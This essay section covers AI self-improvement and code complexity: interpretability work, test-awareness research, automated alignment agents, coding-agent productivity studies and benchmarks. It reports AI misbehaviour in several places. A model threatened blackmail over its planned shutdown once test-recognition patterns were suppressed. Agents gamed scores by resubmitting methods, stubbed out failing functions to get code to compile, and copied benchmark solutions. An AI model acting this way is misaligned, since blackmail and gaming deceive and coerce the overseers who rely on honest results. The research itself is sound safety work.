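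The J-space is an unusually important part of the model's internal activity, but it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal values. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are largely meaningless. The method also identifies which concepts are present without fully explaining how the weights produced them. Nobody has a good way to measure how much of a network people understand, and neither this 10% nor the quarter of prompts in the earlier work is such a measure.

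Sceptics doubt that more work of this kind will be enough. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a popular method for separating features was worse than a simpler one at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and gave the method lower priority. That May, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that a huge network may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, which is close to a complexity brake on interpretability. The J-space is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of their argument, because a small set of patterns explains important behaviour, but it does not show that the rest has a similarly simple explanation.

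Understanding a model can also suggest improvements that people might not otherwise try. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with concepts it could put into words, then training what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. They trained a model to state ethical principles when asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when it wasn't asked to. Suppressing the new patterns the training produced removed most of the gain.

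### Whether a successor keeps the same goals

A test can show that a successor is better at programming. It is harder to test whether the successor has the goals its makers intended, because a system with different goals could behave well whenever it recognized a test.

Anthropic found signs of this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a staged scenario, the model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When researchers suppressed the patterns related to being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This shows that good behaviour on a test can depend partly on recognizing the test, but how the model would behave in a real office remains unknown because the intervention might itself have disturbed its judgement.

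Proof would be more secure than testing, but it also has a limit. Suppose an AI will build a successor only after proving that everything the successor can prove is true. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the AI has to prove that its own rules are sound. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of the relevant kind can do this. A looser standard of trust, like the one people already apply to bridges and medicines, avoids the problem, but then someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

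These difficulties support a narrower version of the complexity brake, in which complexity slows safe improvement rather than all improvement. Developers can raise a model's coding score without understanding its weights, but they may need to understand them to rule out hidden goals. Waiting for that understanding slows progress in general, but if developers don't wait, capability can keep rising while confidence in the system falls behind. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, can keep up now that models help to build their successors.

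### AI systems that repair other models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the best evidence that safety work can also proceed without understanding the weights. The team asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared their results. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the team rejected methods that significantly reduced the small models' general ability.

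For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimized for only one test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The team also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

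As each search went on, the agents' methods became more complicated and scored higher. But among methods from the same stage of a search, the more complicated ones did not reliably score higher, so the added complexity may have contributed little to the gains.

In a test closer to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could supervise a far more capable successor.

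These experiments are good evidence against the view that people must understand a model's weights before they can make it safer. They are much weaker evidence about hidden goals, because the agents worked only on faults that someone already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to be too new or too rare to have tests, and others to appear only in tasks that last days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

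The agents also needed supervision. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

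## How AI coding agents perform on large, long-lived codebases

The agents that repaired small models could test each idea quickly. Much of the software people rely on is far larger and older, and many programmers have worked on it. An agent's change to such code can pass every test the agent runs and still break something elsewhere.

### Working on code too large to read

At roughly ten tokens a line, a program of a million lines takes up about 10 million tokens. A model with a million-token context window could hold a tenth of it, with no room left to work. A coding agent therefore reads only what it expects to need. Suppose a shop wants its website to store prices in pence instead of pounds. An agent would typically:

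1. Search the code for words such as "price" and list the lines that match.
2. Read the parts of the files around the most relevant lines.
3. Edit them to work in pence.
4. Run the program's tests, read any error messages, and go back to searching or editing until the tests pass.

An agent can search even a very large program in seconds, and it has to understand only the code it finds. If few lines match, a large program is hardly more work than a small one.

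This method fails when code depends on prices without mentioning them. A tax report might read the fourth column of the same table by position, not by name. The search misses the report, and if no test covers it, the amounts in the next tax return are a hundred times too large. Someone who had worked at the shop for years might have remembered the report, but an agent usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so it can use only what it finds in the files.

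### METR's trials with experienced developers

In early 2025 METR tested whether AI helped people who already knew a large codebase well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers did a total of 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they regularly worked on. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code and were ten years old, and the developers had worked on them for five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

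Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking for information, but more time writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, two of which directly concern complexity. Developers said that AI did worse in large, complicated projects and that it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. But AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, so part of the result reflects how skilled the developers already were. The trial included no small, new projects for comparison, so it does not show how much the size of the code mattered.

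Those models are now long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the original developers finished tasks 18% faster when they could use AI, and the new ones 4% faster. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take him 20 hours alone but two with AI. Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. If a developer has seven tasks that take an hour either way and three that take 20 hours without AI and two with it, AI cuts the total from 67 hours to 13. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial shows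 no benefit.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers pickier. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

The first trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says he left out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended new work, where he thought AI might have helped more.

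### A benchmark that stopped working

Benchmarks avoid the problem of reluctant volunteers by giving the whole task to an agent. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presented a successor to SWE-bench Verified, which is a checked selection of the SWE-bench problems. The successor has harder tasks and uses code that models had not seen in training. The agent has to add a feature or fix a fault so that new tests pass and existing features still work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro because SWE-bench Verified had become contaminated, meaning that models had already seen some of its material.

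The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation of it in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others check so little that an incomplete solution passes.

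If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because the sound tasks make up only 70% of the total. Lax tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

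The models almost certainly improved a great deal. The tasks stayed the same throughout, so their flaws alone cannot explain a 57-point rise, although newer models may also have been better at exploiting those flaws.

OpenAI traces many of the problems to how open-source projects work. The original requests often left things out because people wrote them for colleagues who could ask questions. An agent that fails one of these tasks may lack the same kind of unwritten knowledge that developers in METR's trial said AI was missing.

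Even a flawless version of this test would not measure how growing complexity makes later changes harder, because each task starts from code that people wrote and ends after one change. An agent could get full marks even if it left every program harder to change.

### Agents that build on their own code

Newer benchmarks have agents keep working on code they wrote earlier. In one by Deng and colleagues, cited in *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents build on their own work through 98 milestones, and pass rates fall from 80% to 38%. This drop could happen without a complexity brake, because a mistake left in the code at one milestone can cause a failure at a later one even if the code is still easy to follow.

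*SlopCodeBench* measures the code itself, tracking how wordy it becomes and how far its structure erodes. It cites earlier findings that AI-written code tends to repeat itself and to contain unnecessary conditions, such as checking for an error that cannot occur. Each condition can double the number of paths through a program, so ten in a row can create 1,024, and anyone changing the code may have to consider them. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of long-term maintenance that starts from Lehman's laws, finds that the leading models have become much better at making code work but still struggle to keep its quality up over many changes.

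In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites and can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

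Each session started with no memory, so Carlini told the agents to keep notes on the state of the project. An agent claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name. This worked well while many separate tests were failing, but building Linux was one big task. In an extreme case of the stepping-on-toes effect, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

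Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler. His program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random few with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in those few, and each agent could look for a different bug. Repeatedly halving the set of possible files finds one bad file among 4,000 in about 12 builds. But some pairs of files caused a failure only when the new compiler compiled both. Halving can miss these pairs because each half may work once the two files are separated, so Carlini had to use a more elaborate search to find them.

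Near the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini made the agents run stricter tests before every change, but could not fully fix several problems. For example, one small part of the startup code for ordinary PCs has to fit within 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version took up more than 60, so the compiler uses GCC for that part. Even with all its optimizations turned off, GCC also produces more efficient programs than the agents' compiler does.

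This looks like a complexity brake, since the same model had more trouble changing the program as it grew. But Carlini did not record how often changes broke something or what each feature cost, and the remaining problems may have been hard for other reasons.

Agents also quickly got further before getting stuck. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but failed to compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 came out three months later.

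Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and, in remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, compared it to a "competent textbook implementation" that a strong undergraduate team might write. A program of this length would take 300 to 900 person-months of work, according to the COCOMO formula. Comparing the agents' work with that estimate overstates their achievement, because their compiler cannot fully replace GCC and they were building a well-understood kind of program with good tests already available. Even so, complexity had not made the work expensive by the time it stalled.

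### The port of Bun

The agents that rewrote Bun handled a program more than five times as long. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its developers had written most of it in the language Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand. The developers kept finding crashes and leaks caused by code that released memory twice, too early or not at all. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run.

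*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5 rewrote Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Bun's creator thought a small team would need a year to do this.

He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust. Other agents traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents worked through all 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changed code, so that the first agent's reasoning would not persuade them. The agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest, but none of the code worked at first.

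Sumner wanted to divide the Rust version into about 100 packages, but the old code was more tangled than he had expected. Many parts depended on each other in circles, and his earlier attempt to separate them had not gone far enough. Agents worked out where the tangled code should go and moved it, which revealed about 16,000 compiler errors for them to fix.

Some agents took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get every package to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. He also noticed long comments justifying awkward workarounds, and told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to explain it. Both problems stopped within hours.

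The project depended on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on the new version. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. By the end, the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

Porting is an unusually favourable task for agents because the old program defines what every part of the new one should do, and agents can translate most files separately. Carlini's agents had a similar advantage because they could use GCC as a reference for correct results. Agents adding new features to an old program with few tests would have no such reference.

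Sumner works for Anthropic, which profits when people use its models for this kind of work. However, Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found what he considered convincing evidence that it runs on the Rust version. This is some outside confirmation that the new version is in use, but it does not show whether the new code will be easier to maintain.

### More code and less review

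*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code).

Ten months after the announcement, each active developer was making 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. This is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and some other ways of calculating the effect give smaller results. The company had no limits on AI spending, so most companies would probably gain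 less.

Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones. The 12% gain could be due to chance. This is more direct evidence than METR's trials that AI helps less with old code, because it compares old and new code within the same company, using the same tools. It isn't conclusive, because the older code includes a large core in Ruby while the newer code uses more modern technology, and the models may be better at the newer languages.

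Agents may also have made later work harder. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and others studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor. The projects produced code faster for a while, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. The researchers also found signs that the extra complexity later slowed the projects down, as the complexity brake predicts.

Other results are more reassuring. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI than other code. At the company they studied, the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. But developers usually undo a change because someone noticed a fault, so this measure can miss code that has become harder to work on but has no faults.

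AI agents also speed up writing code more than they speed up releasing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. With the newest agents, developers saved 180% more changes to their code. According to MIT Sloan, they started 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. New apps appeared in app stores somewhat faster, but total app use did not increase.

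Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the parts of the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. For illustration, suppose the two count equally. If *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, each starting at 1, then:

output = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

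Raising *A* to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26%. This bottleneck may have little to do with complexity. People also have to decide what to make, and customers have limited time for new apps.

Human review is another bottleneck, as Anthropic found. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that had a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share of changes that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

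The pattern elsewhere is similar but less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines more than 2,000 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for changes that did show signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis gives each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for much of it. Among the contributors whose work showed the most automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

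The people submitting the code may not know it well either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 67.5% of open-source changes made by people working with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Most of these changes got no explicit review. Projects approved them faster when the contributor had little ownership of the code, while the reverse was true of changes people wrote without AI.

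### Whether agents reduce the cost of complexity or add to it

So far, agents have probably saved more work than their extra code has created. The company's codebase grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million during the study. With COCOMO's exponent of 1.2, that growth would raise the effort per line by about 10%, far less than the 46% gain in output. But this estimate holds only if the code is as well organized as before. In the older repositories, the estimated 12% gain in output would barely offset the extra effort.

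Agents also make it easier to simplify code, which maintenance teams seldom have time to do. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to improve the compiler's structure. Sumner writes that the choice of programming language used to be irreversible for a project like Bun. He switched Bun to Rust, whose compiler now handles many memory details that his team previously had to get right themselves.

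Whether programs become simpler therefore depends partly on what people ask agents to do. At the company He and colleagues studied, routine upkeep, including updates, tests and clean-up, grew only as fast as the total number of changes, while new features and bug fixes grew faster.

Complexity still makes coding agents less effective. They do worse when they build on their own code, and they seem to help less with old code than with new. This hasn't stopped them, because the models have improved faster than the codebases have grown. The length of the tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, while the company's code took more than two years to grow by 60%. If the models stopped improving, companies would still have the extra code, and fewer people would have read it.
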